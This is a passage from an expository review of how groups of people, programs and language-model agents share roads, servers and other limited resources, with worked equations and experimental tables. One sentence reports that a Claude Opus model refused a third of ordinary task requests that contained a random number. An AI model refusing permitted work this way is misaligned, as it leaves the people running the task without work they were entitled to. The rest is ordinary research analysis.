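which equals one half when x is about 0.3. Warned agents are much further from one half than the others, so it takes only a few of them to correct the imbalance.

This calculation gets the best number of warnings about right but underestimates the average time. For the best mixtures in the experiment, it predicts just over 60 minutes, while the actual averages were 64 or 65. It leaves out day-to-day variation, and agents may also change their habits when they share the roads with a different group.

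Whoever sends the messages has to know how each group will react in order to choose how many agents to warn. If plain travel times drew only 60 percent of agents to the emptier road, the right fraction to warn would be 18 percent, and 30 percent would be too many. In this experiment, warning some of the agents worked no better than giving everyone the bare tip, since both produced an average of 64 minutes.

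### People given the same messages

In September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues ran the game with 240 people recruited online, in 12 groups of 20 that each played 40 rounds. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and six saw the tip and warning, in the same words the agents had received. Each person earned a fixed payment plus a bonus of up to £2, which was larger if their own trips were shorter.

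These groups averaged 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, while groups of 20 GPT agents had averaged 73 and 96. Twenty people choosing by fair coin toss would be expected to average 62.0 minutes, so these groups did about as well as random choice. The students in the experiment by Selten and colleagues did slightly better than random choice.

About four in five people said that the report had influenced them moderately or strongly. Under the warning, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected others to switch. Actual choices were almost evenly split under either message, with 51 percent going to the previously emptier road.

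The balance came from differences between people. Ezaki and colleagues measured how often each person took the emptier road. Under the warning, these individual shares had a standard deviation of 0.27, about three times what chance would produce if everyone had the same tendency. The differences also lasted, with a correlation of 0.81 between people's shares in the first and second halves of the session. Among GPT agents, the spread was no larger than chance would produce, and 98 of 100 warned agents took the emptier road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

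Such differences can help in two ways. Followers and avoiders offset each other, so a message that sways some people need not tip the whole group. Lasting differences also reduce the swings. If person i takes the emptier road with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the variance of the number who take it is

sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = N[p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of the pᵢ],

where p̄ is the average probability. If everybody is the same, the variance of the pᵢ is zero and the swings are those of ordinary random choice. If half the group always follows the tip and the other half never does, the swings disappear.

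For differences as large as those Ezaki and colleagues found, this formula gives an average of about 61.5 minutes. The real groups took slightly longer, so part of the small gain must have been lost, presumably because some people reacted alike on the same day. Differences between people are a plausible reason for the balance, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. Researchers could test it by forming groups entirely of followers or entirely of avoiders and seeing whether the roads became crowded.

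The comparison between people and agents is also inexact because the two groups worked under different conditions. People had ten seconds for most decisions and earned money for short trips. Their instructions, unlike the agents' prompts, did not ask them to think about how others would react. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, treated people and agents more alike in a different routing game by adapting their prompt from the script of an earlier experiment with people. Ezaki and colleagues gave no human group the tip without the warning, so the effect of the warning alone on people is unknown. These gaps do not make it likely that people would have frozen as the agents did, since people stayed close to an even split with both of the messages they received.

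### People and agents on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and GPT agents into the same groups of 20. Eight groups had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. Every player received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which. The agents were not told that any players were human. The first and last rows of the table come from the earlier experiments.

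| Agents | People | Minutes, people | Minutes, agents | Minutes, whole group | People taking the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 62 | – | 62 | 51% |
| 5 | 15 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 | 83% |
| 15 | 5 | 44 | 80 | 71 | 91% |
| 20 | 0 | – | 96 | 96 | – |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it. With 15 agents, 62 percent of people took it in rounds 2 to 5, and 95 percent did in rounds 31 to 40. The group averaged 71 minutes, which was almost the best the people could achieve. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes, the people need 40, and the average is 70. An agent that joined the people would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44, but agents rarely did.

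People could exploit the agents without understanding them. At the end, they estimated on average that AI agents made up 63, 67 and 69 percent of the players, when the true shares were 25, 50 and 75 percent. But they could see that one road stayed fast. With 15 agents, the tip named the same road every day, and people could stay on whichever road had worked. They changed roads after 73 percent of slow trips and 22 percent of fast ones. In the all-human groups given the same message, the rates were 47 and 43 percent, because a fast trip there was a poor guide to the next one.

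The agents here resemble the producers in the model of financial markets, and the people resemble the speculators. People who exploit the pattern that the agents create also shorten the agents' trips. Ten people are just enough to remove the pattern left by ten agents, and they nearly did so, but five people are too few to remove the pattern left by 15 agents, so each person keeps benefiting from it.

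The split became more uneven as the number of agents rose in all eight sets of three groups. If the sets were independent, the chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 256. They may not have been, because people in several sets joined during the same recruitment sessions, and if those sets count as one, the evidence is much weaker. Groups with fewer agents needed more people and filled up first, so people who arrived early were more often in those groups. Ezaki and colleagues had also seen some results when they arranged the last six groups, which replaced two stopped by a server fault and four that had never formed.

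These problems hardly affect the main result. Every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with fewer. This was unavoidable with 15 of the 20 drivers being agents on the same road, whoever the other five were. The order of recruitment could have affected how fast people adapted, and another team would need to repeat the experiment with random assignment to check that.

On average, the groups with ten agents did as well as the all-human groups, but the agents' trips took over nine minutes longer than the people's. A traffic authority that looked only at group averages would miss this difference. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The agents in the experiment had no clients. If they had been driving for clients, people who chose their own road would have gained at the expense of those who delegated the choice,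 though the clients might have noticed the delays and changed the agents' instructions.

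## Programs that share servers

Computer programs faced a version of the two-road problem decades before language models. In the 1980s, offices and laboratories linked their computers, and a program could look for a free machine elsewhere on the network. Huberman, in *The Ecology of Computation*, observed that these networks seldom had a central scheduler. Each program had to choose a machine for itself, often using outdated information. In 1988 Huberman and Tad Hogg published a mathematical model of such a *computational ecosystem*. A year later, simulations by Kephart and others agreed with the model's equation, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013).

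### How delay turns a correction into a swing

Suppose 100 programs share two identical servers, A and B. Every minute a tenth of the programs on each server reconsider, and they all choose whichever server the latest report shows as less busy. A has had 70 programs for some time. The table gives the number on A when the report is current and when it is five minutes old.

| Minute | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
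|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current report | 70 | 51 | 46 | 52 | 47 | 52 | 47 |
| Report five minutes old | 70 | 51 | 37 | 27 | 47 | 61 | 72 |

With a current report, the programs stay split almost evenly between the servers. With a report that is five minutes old, A becomes the emptier server in minute 4, but this doesn't appear in the report until minute 9, and programs keep leaving A in the meantime. They then return to A for five minutes too long, and the swing repeats every 18 minutes.

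In Huberman and Hogg's model, which Youssefmir and Huberman describe in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, programs reconsider at random moments and slightly misjudge what each resource will pay. Let f be the share of programs using the first of two resources, and let ρ be the chance that a program chooses it on reconsidering. Then

rate of change of f = α(ρ − f),

where α is how often a program reconsiders. The delay enters through ρ, which depends on what f was some time ago.

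In one example, the first resource pays 4 + 7f − 5.33f² and the second pays 4 + 3f, where f is the fraction of programs using the first. Both pay 6.25 when three quarters of the programs use the first, and this split also gives the highest total payoff. Programs with current information settle at about 70 percent instead, because they misjudge the payoffs. If each program reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the 70 percent split is stable only while the information is less than about 0.6 units old.

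When nearly all the programs used information 5 units old, their swings were chaotic, staying within limits but following no regular cycle. The payoffs help to explain this. The first resource has no advantage over the second when it is empty or three quarters full, and its advantage is greatest in between. Very different reports of how full it is can therefore produce the same reaction, which is a common feature of chaotic systems.

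### Rewarding whatever works

Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Programs can choose between strategies, which may differ in how old their information is. From time to time a program chooses again, picking each strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the population's total payoff. If 5 percent of the programs use a strategy and earn 10 percent of the payoff, that strategy will therefore spread.

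Older information can be more useful than newer information when usage moves in cycles. In the example with two servers, a program relying on the five-minute-old report chooses the wrong server more than half the time. An 18-minute-old report is almost always right, because usage has returned to the same point in its cycle. Programs that used the older report would move against the crowd and earn more, so others would adopt it. The swings would then shrink, and so would the older report's advantage.

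Youssefmir and Huberman's example had 100 strategies with delays ranging from 5 to 45 units, and 99 percent of programs began with the shortest delay. After early swings, the population reached a stable mix of strategies and a steady split between the resources. Hogg and Huberman's scheme produces variety even though it rewards only success, because programs that all use the same information create swings that other strategies can exploit.

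In simulations with 5,000 programs, Youssefmir and Huberman found long stable periods interrupted by sudden bursts of swings in usage. When both resources give the same payoff, every strategy's share of the total payoff equals its share of the programs, so the rewards no longer favour any particular mix of strategies. The mix then drifts at random until it can no longer keep usage steady. The swings return, and the rewards again favour strategies that damp them. When programs changed strategy more often, bursts were more frequent but ended sooner.

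Permanent differences between programs can also prevent swings. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares two kinds. If programs have different built-in preferences for a resource, the population settles away from its original balance and loses some payoff. Different costs of switching don't move the balance, because no program gains by switching when both resources give the same payoff.

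### Why the emptiest-looking server can be a bad choice

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models jobs that choose a server once and then wait in its queue. Jobs arrive at random at 100 servers, which are busy 90 percent of the time. A notice board shows the length of every queue but is updated only at intervals. The unit of time is the average time a server takes to finish a job, so about 90 jobs arrive per unit and a busy server finishes about one.

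A job that picks a server at random spends an average of 10 units of time in the system. Joining the shortest queue is much faster if the board showing queue lengths is always current. But Mitzenmacher found that even a short interval between updates can make this rule worse than random choice, especially when the servers are busy.

Suppose ten servers have empty queues when the board is updated. Every new job goes to one of these ten until the next update, so each receives about nine jobs per unit of time and finishes one, while the other 90 servers receive none. Mitzenmacher compares this to shoppers rushing to a newly opened supermarket checkout and calls it herd behaviour. It is herding by common response, because all the jobs are assigned using the same board.

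A simple alternative is for each job to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter posted queue. Each server is among a job's two picks only 2 percent of the time, so it can receive at most 1.8 jobs per unit of time, twice the average, however empty it looks. With three picks the limit is 2.7, which helps explain why comparing two servers beat comparing three over a wide range of update intervals.

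Comparing two servers also works well when the information is current. In *The Power of Two Random Choices*, Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman consider n jobs placed on n servers. With random placement, the busiest server ends up with about log n / log log n jobs. If each job in turn compares two randomly chosen servers and goes to the less busy one, the figure falls to about log log n / log 2, which grows far more slowly.

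In another version, every job saw the queues as they had been a fixed time earlier. Jobs that compared two servers took 3.2 time units on average when the information was 1 unit old, 4.9 when it was 5 units old and 6.7 when it was 10 units old. Choosing a server at random works better than comparing two only when the information is very old.

When every job follows the two-server rule, the result is not always an equilibrium. Mitzenmacher let some jobs ignore the rule and join the shortest posted queue among all 100 servers.

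| Age of information | Jobs ignoring the rule | Average time, rule followers | Average time, rule breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.22 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.26 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.96 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 5% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.71 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.81 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 25% | 8.24 | 10.94 |

Jobs that break the rule benefit when information is fresh. When it is 5 units old, the advantage disappears once about 5 percent of jobs break the rule, which is close to an equilibrium between the two strategies. When it is 10 units old, even the first few rule breakers gain nothing on average, and if a quarter of jobs break the rule, those jobs do worse than they would by choosing at random.

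Herding was also much weaker, and all the rules performed far better, when Mitzenmacher drew the age of each job's information at random while keeping the average age the same. Jobs that arrived together were now assigned using queue lengths from different times, so they often went to different servers. Some jobs also had very recent information, so the variation in age does not explain all of the improvement.

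The designers of TranSend, a web service of the 1990s, ran into this problem when queue lengths oscillated rapidly because load reports arrived only at intervals. They essentially solved it by having the software add each new job to the last reported queue length as soon as it assigned the job. Exact queue lengths are still unavailable in large production services, according to *Balanced allocation* (2026).

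### Sixteen agents and a server that recovers

Mitzenmacher's jobs follow fixed rules, but a language model could infer that an old report may be out of date. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents would notice that a failed server had recovered, and whether they would then use it well.

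Each of 16 agents had one job to complete within four rounds. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could handle, a lottery decided which ones it completed, and the rest could try again in the next round. The agents could not communicate, and each had instructions to complete only its own job. They all saw the same report of the servers' capacities, which was two rounds old.

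| Round | A's true capacity | A's reported capacity | B's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

All 16 jobs could finish if the agents used both servers fully. First, an agent has to try server A while the report still shows it as unavailable. Then the others have to act on that success, and the agents have to spread the remaining jobs over both servers. Ezaki and colleagues tested these steps separately by having a computer program make the agents' early choices, so that every group faced the same situation.

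### Discovering the recovery

To test discovery, the program sent every unfinished job to B in the first two rounds. The twelve agents remaining in round 3 could choose freely. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither model chose A in any of 1,152 decisions, whether given the basic instructions or an added reminder of the rules.

Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that server A might recover once to a capacity of six and would then stay available. They did not say when this might happen or tell the agents to try A. About 1 percent of agents chose A when given a short version of the capacity report, compared with 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents given a longer version. Most of this difference came from giving an observation time for each server, although the short report already stated when the capacities had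 been observed.

More exploration sometimes led to fewer completed jobs. In that round, Luna groups completed 7.5 of a possible eight jobs, while Haiku groups completed only 6.1 because in 11 of 12 groups every agent tried A, leaving B unused.

The agents could also learn of the recovery from the previous round's traffic figures. When all the choices were free, the instructions were basic and the report was long, Haiku agents missed 74 percent of deadlines without these figures and 20 percent with them. In most groups that saw the figures, at least one agent succeeded at A in round 3, and the others learned of it from the figures.

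The same traffic figures delayed the jobs when no server had failed. All 16 Luna agents first chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten agents whose jobs failed then all moved to B, which was idle and completed two, and the remaining eight all returned to A. Without the figures, most agents whose jobs A had rejected tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. The figures therefore helped agents discover that a server had recovered, but made them switch servers together when none had failed.

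### Acting on a success

To test the second step, the program sent one agent to A in round 3 and the other 11 to B. One job finished at A and two at B, leaving nine agents with a final choice. Only some groups then saw a record of the success at A. The capacity report still showed A at zero.

Among agents that knew a recovery would last, the record raised the share choosing A from 18 to 86 percent for Luna and from 25 to 100 percent for Haiku, averaged over the two report formats. Haiku agents given only the reminder of the rules went from never to always choosing A. A population that is unable to make a discovery can therefore still readily use one made by somebody else.

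The record changed decisions mainly because it was newer than the report. When Ezaki and colleagues shortened the report's delay to one round, the report already showed that A had recovered, and the record changed far fewer decisions.

### Spreading nine jobs over two servers

If m of the nine agents choose A and b choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. When nobody waits, the possibilities are:

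| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 |

The servers complete eight jobs if the agents split seven and two or six and three between A and B, but only the first split is an equilibrium. In that split, an agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7, and moving to B would lower its chance to 2/3. An agent at B is certain to succeed, and moving to A would lower its chance to 3/4. With six and three, an agent at B could raise its chance from 2/3 to 6/7 by moving. The nine agents had identical prompts and, like the pool's members, no way to agree on who should go where.

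If every agent independently chooses A with the same probability p, the expected number of completed jobs is highest at p = 0.74, where it is 7.40. At that value, an extra request to either server has a 34 percent chance of filling a place that would otherwise stay idle. This is the right chance to compare across servers when the goal is to complete the most jobs as a group. An agent that cares only about its own job instead compares its chances in the lotteries, and it prefers A because its chance is 86 percent there and 71 percent at B.

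As more agents choose A, these chances of success move closer together. They are equal at p = 0.81, the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Every request then succeeds with probability 0.81, so the group completes 9 × 0.81, or 7.29, jobs on average. Self-interest therefore reduces the total by only about a tenth of a job compared with the best the agents could do by choosing independently.

The agents did much worse than this. In the first tests with the shared record, all nine Haiku agents chose A in each of the 24 groups that knew a recovery would last, so six jobs finished and B went unused. This is far from an equilibrium, because any one agent could have raised its chance of finishing from 2/3 to certainty by choosing B. Ezaki and colleagues later compared five models, using 24 groups for each condition. The last column shows the results when every agent also saw its own random number between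 0 and 1, without being told its purpose.

| Model | Jobs completed, no record | With shared record | With record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

The shared record helped Sol a great deal, because hardly any of its agents had chosen A without it. It made little difference to the number of jobs that Luna and Haiku completed. Many of their agents were already trying A in this round of tests, more than in some earlier tests with the same prompts. Gemini agents had the opposite problem to the others, sending about two thirds of their requests to B, the smaller server, when they had the record. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number, which explains its poor result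 in the last column.

Not knowing how many others were still competing does not seem to explain why the agents concentrated on A. Telling them that nine agents remained did not change any of Haiku's choices. It made Luna agents choose A more often with the short report and less often with the long one, with no effect on average.

Copying cannot explain the crowding either, since no agent saw another's current choice. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents chose each server in 11 of the 12 groups given the same prompt, then used these rates to predict how many jobs the remaining group would complete if its members chose independently. When choices varied, the predictions were off by an average of only 0.06 jobs. Agents given the same prompt seem to have chosen almost independently, but usually with a probability of choosing A far too close to 1. About 74 percent of Luna agents given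 the short report happened to choose A, and their groups completed 7.33 jobs on average, close to the best possible result for independent choice.

### The same number or different numbers

The private numbers might have helped simply because they made the prompt longer or mentioned a random draw. To check this, Ezaki and colleagues generated 24 random numbers and showed each to nine agents. They grouped the agents so that all nine members of a group had the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped.

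| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group | Requests to A, same / different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 | 74% / 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 | 66% / 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 | 100% / 98% |

Sol agents with a common number chose A 74 percent of the time, exactly the best probability for independent choice. If they had chosen independently, they would have completed about 7.40 jobs. But 17 of the 24 groups sent all their requests to A, and the other seven sent nearly all of theirs to B. The formula for the variance of a total gives a correlation of more than 0.8 between two agents' choices, which can't be detected from how often the agents chose each server overall.

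Sol seems to have compared the number with a threshold. In a separate test with private numbers, its agents never chose B in the 150 decisions where the number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of the 66 where the number was higher. Under this rule, a few members of most groups choose B if each agent has a different number, but almost all make the same choice if they share one. Haiku ignored the number, so giving its agents different ones had no effect.

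*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had already reported this pattern in a simpler task. Each agent in a group of four decided separately whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f was the fraction taking part. If each agent takes part independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056. If all four always make the same choice and take part a third of the time, the average loss is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22.

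The agents saw an identifier, a long random string with no bearing on the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When agents had different identifiers, their losses were between 0.04 and 0.05, slightly lower than the random-choice benchmark. When they shared one, 91 percent of Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini groups were unanimous, and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. Sol groups with no identifier were unanimous only slightly more often than independent choice would predict, so identical prompts were not enough to cause the unanimity.

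Giving agents different inputs does not help if the inputs differ only in a part that the agents ignore. In another condition, every agent had its own identifier, but all the identifiers began with the same creation time, as many do in real software. This placed every identifier in the lowest third of the range, so more than 90 percent of agents took part. The losses were 0.39 for Sol and 0.37 for Gemini, higher than with a shared identifier.

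An explicit rule can make agents use their private numbers. In the server task, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and left the others free to decide. Haiku groups then completed 7.33 jobs, up from 6.00. Luna groups fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents left free to decide also chose B. A later rule also told those agents to choose A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

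Even if every agent follows such a rule, some capacity goes unused, because the number of agents with a low draw varies from group to group. Over many draws, no rule of this kind can average more than 7.40. To finish eight jobs every time, the agents need assigned roles or someone to direct them. Ezaki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a coordinator that assigns jobs one by one and subtracts each from the remaining capacity. This resembles TranSend's solution.

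### When everyone can choose the same server

Unanimous choices waste capacity only when the chosen server cannot handle all the jobs in time. If n jobs remain, the capacities of A and B are a and b, and there are h rounds left, then sending every job to A leaves

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs unfinished that the two servers together could have completed. Ezaki and colleagues checked this formula by changing one condition at a time. All the agents saw the record of the success at A.

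| Situation | Both servers could finish | A alone could finish | Predicted loss | Haiku's loss | Luna's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, capacities 6 and 2, one round | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| A's capacity reduced to 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Only six jobs left | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds left | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only six jobs left, the shared record raised Luna's completed jobs from 2.54 to 6.00, and the agents lost nothing by ignoring B. When A's capacity was three, the same record reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because the agents had spread out well without it but crowded onto A when they had it.

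With two rounds left, all nine jobs finish even if every agent keeps choosing A. Six finish in the first round and three in the second. If the agents had used both servers fully, eight would have finished in the first round, so choosing only A still delays two jobs by a round.

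## Whether more capable AI agents share a limited resource less well

In the server tests, stronger language models sometimes spread out better than weaker ones and sometimes worse. Some researchers go further and claim that groups of more capable agents tend to share a scarce resource less well. The usual argument, which predates language models, is that good reasoners draw the same conclusion from the same facts and so act alike.

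### More computing in the bar game

Rand and Stonedahl, whose agents evolved their predictors for the El Farol bar, expected agents that reason too much to use the bar as poorly as agents that don't reason at all. If every agent tosses a fair coin, only 50 of the 100 agents come on average. Perfect reasoners would either all make the same forecast, and so all go or all stay at home, or make forecasts scattered evenly on both sides of the limit. Their attendance would also average about 50, so Rand and Stonedahl expected average attendance to be highest for agents of moderate ability.

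Rand and Stonedahl's simulations supported the second half of this prediction. Average attendance was lower and swung more widely when the agents searched harder. Rand and Stonedahl call these results tentative. They considered whether the total amount of evolution mattered more than the weekly amount, in which case slower agents would eventually behave like faster ones, but their first checks did not support this.

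Agents that chose at random might have done better still, depending on how likely each was to go. If all 100 people go with probability 0.5, about 49 enjoy the bar in an average week. With probability 0.6, only about 30 do, because the bar is too full almost half the time. If attendance was roughly bell-shaped, its mean and spread in Fogel and colleagues' simulations imply that about 27 of their evolving agents enjoyed the bar in an average week.

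### Larger and smaller language models

Mori and Johnson tested the claim on commercial language models and reported 43 runs in February 2026. In each run, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit from a supply that could provide one or two. Each agent knew the number of agents N, the capacity C and the total number of requests in recent rounds, and was told to win as often as possible. Agents that made a request won if the round's total was at most C, and agents that held back won if it was above C.

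With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the supply in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. Both groups did worse than Mori and Johnson's benchmark, in which each agent independently makes a request with probability one half, so that average demand equals capacity. Agents following that rule overload the supply 31.25 percent of the time. Mori and Johnson concluded that greater ability may have made the models' choices more alike.

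### What the payoffs reward

Self-interested agents would not follow the C/N benchmark under these payoffs. Suppose three of the four agents each request with probability one half. If the fourth requests, it wins when at most one of the other three does, which happens half the time. If it holds back, it wins only when all three request, which happens one time in eight, so an agent trying to win should request every time.

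In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the two choices must win equally often. If the other three agents each request with probability p, this means

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³.

The left side is the chance that at most one of them requests, and the right side is the chance that all three do. The equation simplifies to 1 − 3p² + p³ = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.65. The supply overloads when at least three of the four agents request, which has probability

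4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.57.

With three agents and one unit, the condition is (1 − p)² = p², so p is one half. The same calculation for each version of the game gives:

| Agents | Capacity | Overload at probability C/N | Equilibrium probability | Overload in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 30% | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 0.65 | 57% |

In the middle row, an agent that holds back can never win, because the other two cannot overload the supply alone. The only sensible choice for each agent is therefore to request every time, even though this guarantees an overload.

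The smaller models' 53.8 percent is slightly better than the equilibrium for independent self-interested play, and the larger models' 72.5 percent is about 16 points worse. The larger models exceed the C/N benchmark by 41 points, and the payoffs alone would account for about 26 of those. Mori and Johnson chose the lower C/N benchmark because it is more useful to an operator who wants to prevent overloads, but the agents had instructions to win, not to protect the supply.

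A small change to the payoffs would bring the two aims closer together. Suppose holding back were always worth 0, as staying at home is in the swimming pool example. With four agents and two units, each agent's equilibrium probability of making a request would then be one half, and the supply would be overloaded 31 percent of the time. The original rule encourages requests because it penalises an agent for holding back whenever the supply is not overloaded, even if every unit is in use.

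### Similar reasoning or frequent requests

An overload rate does not show whether agents acted together. Four independent agents would also overload the supply in 72.5 percent of rounds if each requested 74 percent of the time, and in 53.8 percent of rounds if each requested 64 percent of the time. The whole gap between larger and smaller models could therefore come from larger models requesting somewhat more often, with no correlation between their choices.

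Mori and Johnson's other tests, in which all three agents in a group had the same short personality description, point in this direction. Cautious agents overloaded a one-unit supply in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, trend-followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent. For each group, Mori and Johnson calculated an effective number of independent agents, which is 3 if the agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. It was between 2.88 and 2.98 for these groups, compared with 2.80 for a control group that tossed fair coins. The optimists' choices were thus hardly correlated, and they overloaded the supply because each requested it nearly all the time.

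These personality effects also make the comparison between larger and smaller models hard to interpret. Changing the personality description shifted the overload rate by up to 64 points, while the difference between the two sets of models was 19. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the mix of personalities may have differed between the sets. The source of randomness may also have differed, because the software reversed 15 percent of the agents' decisions in some runs but not in others. Mori and Johnson give no margins of error for the two overload rates.

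Two of Mori and Johnson's figures are also hard to reconcile if they describe the same runs. With four agents and two units, every overload involves at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But they place 19 of 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a category whose members did so in only 21 percent of rounds on average.

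That category is one of three "tribes" reported to emerge among the agents. An algorithm sorted 154 agents from separate runs into three clusters by how often they requested the resource and how well they did. Most members of a tribe therefore never interacted. The personality prompts also explain part of the sorting. Optimists and trend-followers, for instance, were mostly in the cluster that requested most often.

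### Five levels of sophistication

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of seven agents with capacities from one to six. The language models were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Johnson chose them to represent AI running on small devices without an internet connection.

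The models did not reason about the game. Each read a list of recent totals, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave probabilities for the next digit. A separate program added up the probabilities of all totals within capacity. An agent then followed this forecast or did the opposite, depending on a number called its disposition, which ran from 0 (always the opposite) to 1 (always follow). If the forecast gives a chance P that there will be room and the disposition is d, the agent requests with probability

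dP + (1 − d)(1 − P).

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, with agents also forming groups |

When capacity was below half the number of agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. Above half, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest and hardly ever overloaded the supply. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, as they also did with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when resources are scarce and helps when they are plentiful.

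Johnson attributes the crossover to group size. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If each group acts as a unit, the swings in demand grow with the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. A group of six and a single agent would give 37, and a group of seven 49. Johnson argues that grouping therefore limits the swings, and that overloads become rare once the groups fit within the capacity. However, seven independent agents would give only 7 by the same measure.

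The crossover can also arise without groups or language models. At levels 4 and 5, the agents' starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average one half. If the models all make the same forecast, the average probability of requesting is also one half, whatever the forecast or the capacity. Average demand from the seven agents therefore starts at about 3.5, much as if they were tossing fair coins. At level 1, the agents toss a coin whose odds are already adjusted to the capacity. The next table compares overload rates for the two kinds of coin with seven independent agents.

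| Capacity | Probability C/N | Probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of three and four, as Johnson's curves do, because the two coins are identical when C/N is one half. At a capacity of one, level 5 overloaded the supply 91.5 percent of the time, close to the 94 percent for fair coins. This comparison leaves out the later adaptation of the agents' dispositions and does not cover level 3. But it suggests that level 1 does better under scarcity largely because it knows C and N, which Johnson does not tell the other agents.

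Average demand may also explain why grouping reduced overloads by about 12 points at a capacity of two but increased them when capacity was high. If average demand stays near 3.5 and grouping widens the swings around it, demand would fall below two more often, reducing overloads at that capacity, but would also rise above five more often, increasing overloads when capacity is high.

A separate layer of code assigns agents to groups and moves a dissatisfied agent to the group that best matches its disposition. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups without this code. Some agents are also reported to "profit handsomely" under scarcity, but their high scores must have come mostly from holding back rather than from getting the resource. At a capacity of one, agents that followed their forecasts won 84 percent of rounds, even though the supply was overloaded in more than nine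 rounds out of ten.

None of the five levels tests whether a more capable model does worse, because all of them except the coin flips use models from the same small range. Johnson relies on the study with Mori for evidence that larger models show a similar problem.

### Agents that talk to or watch one another

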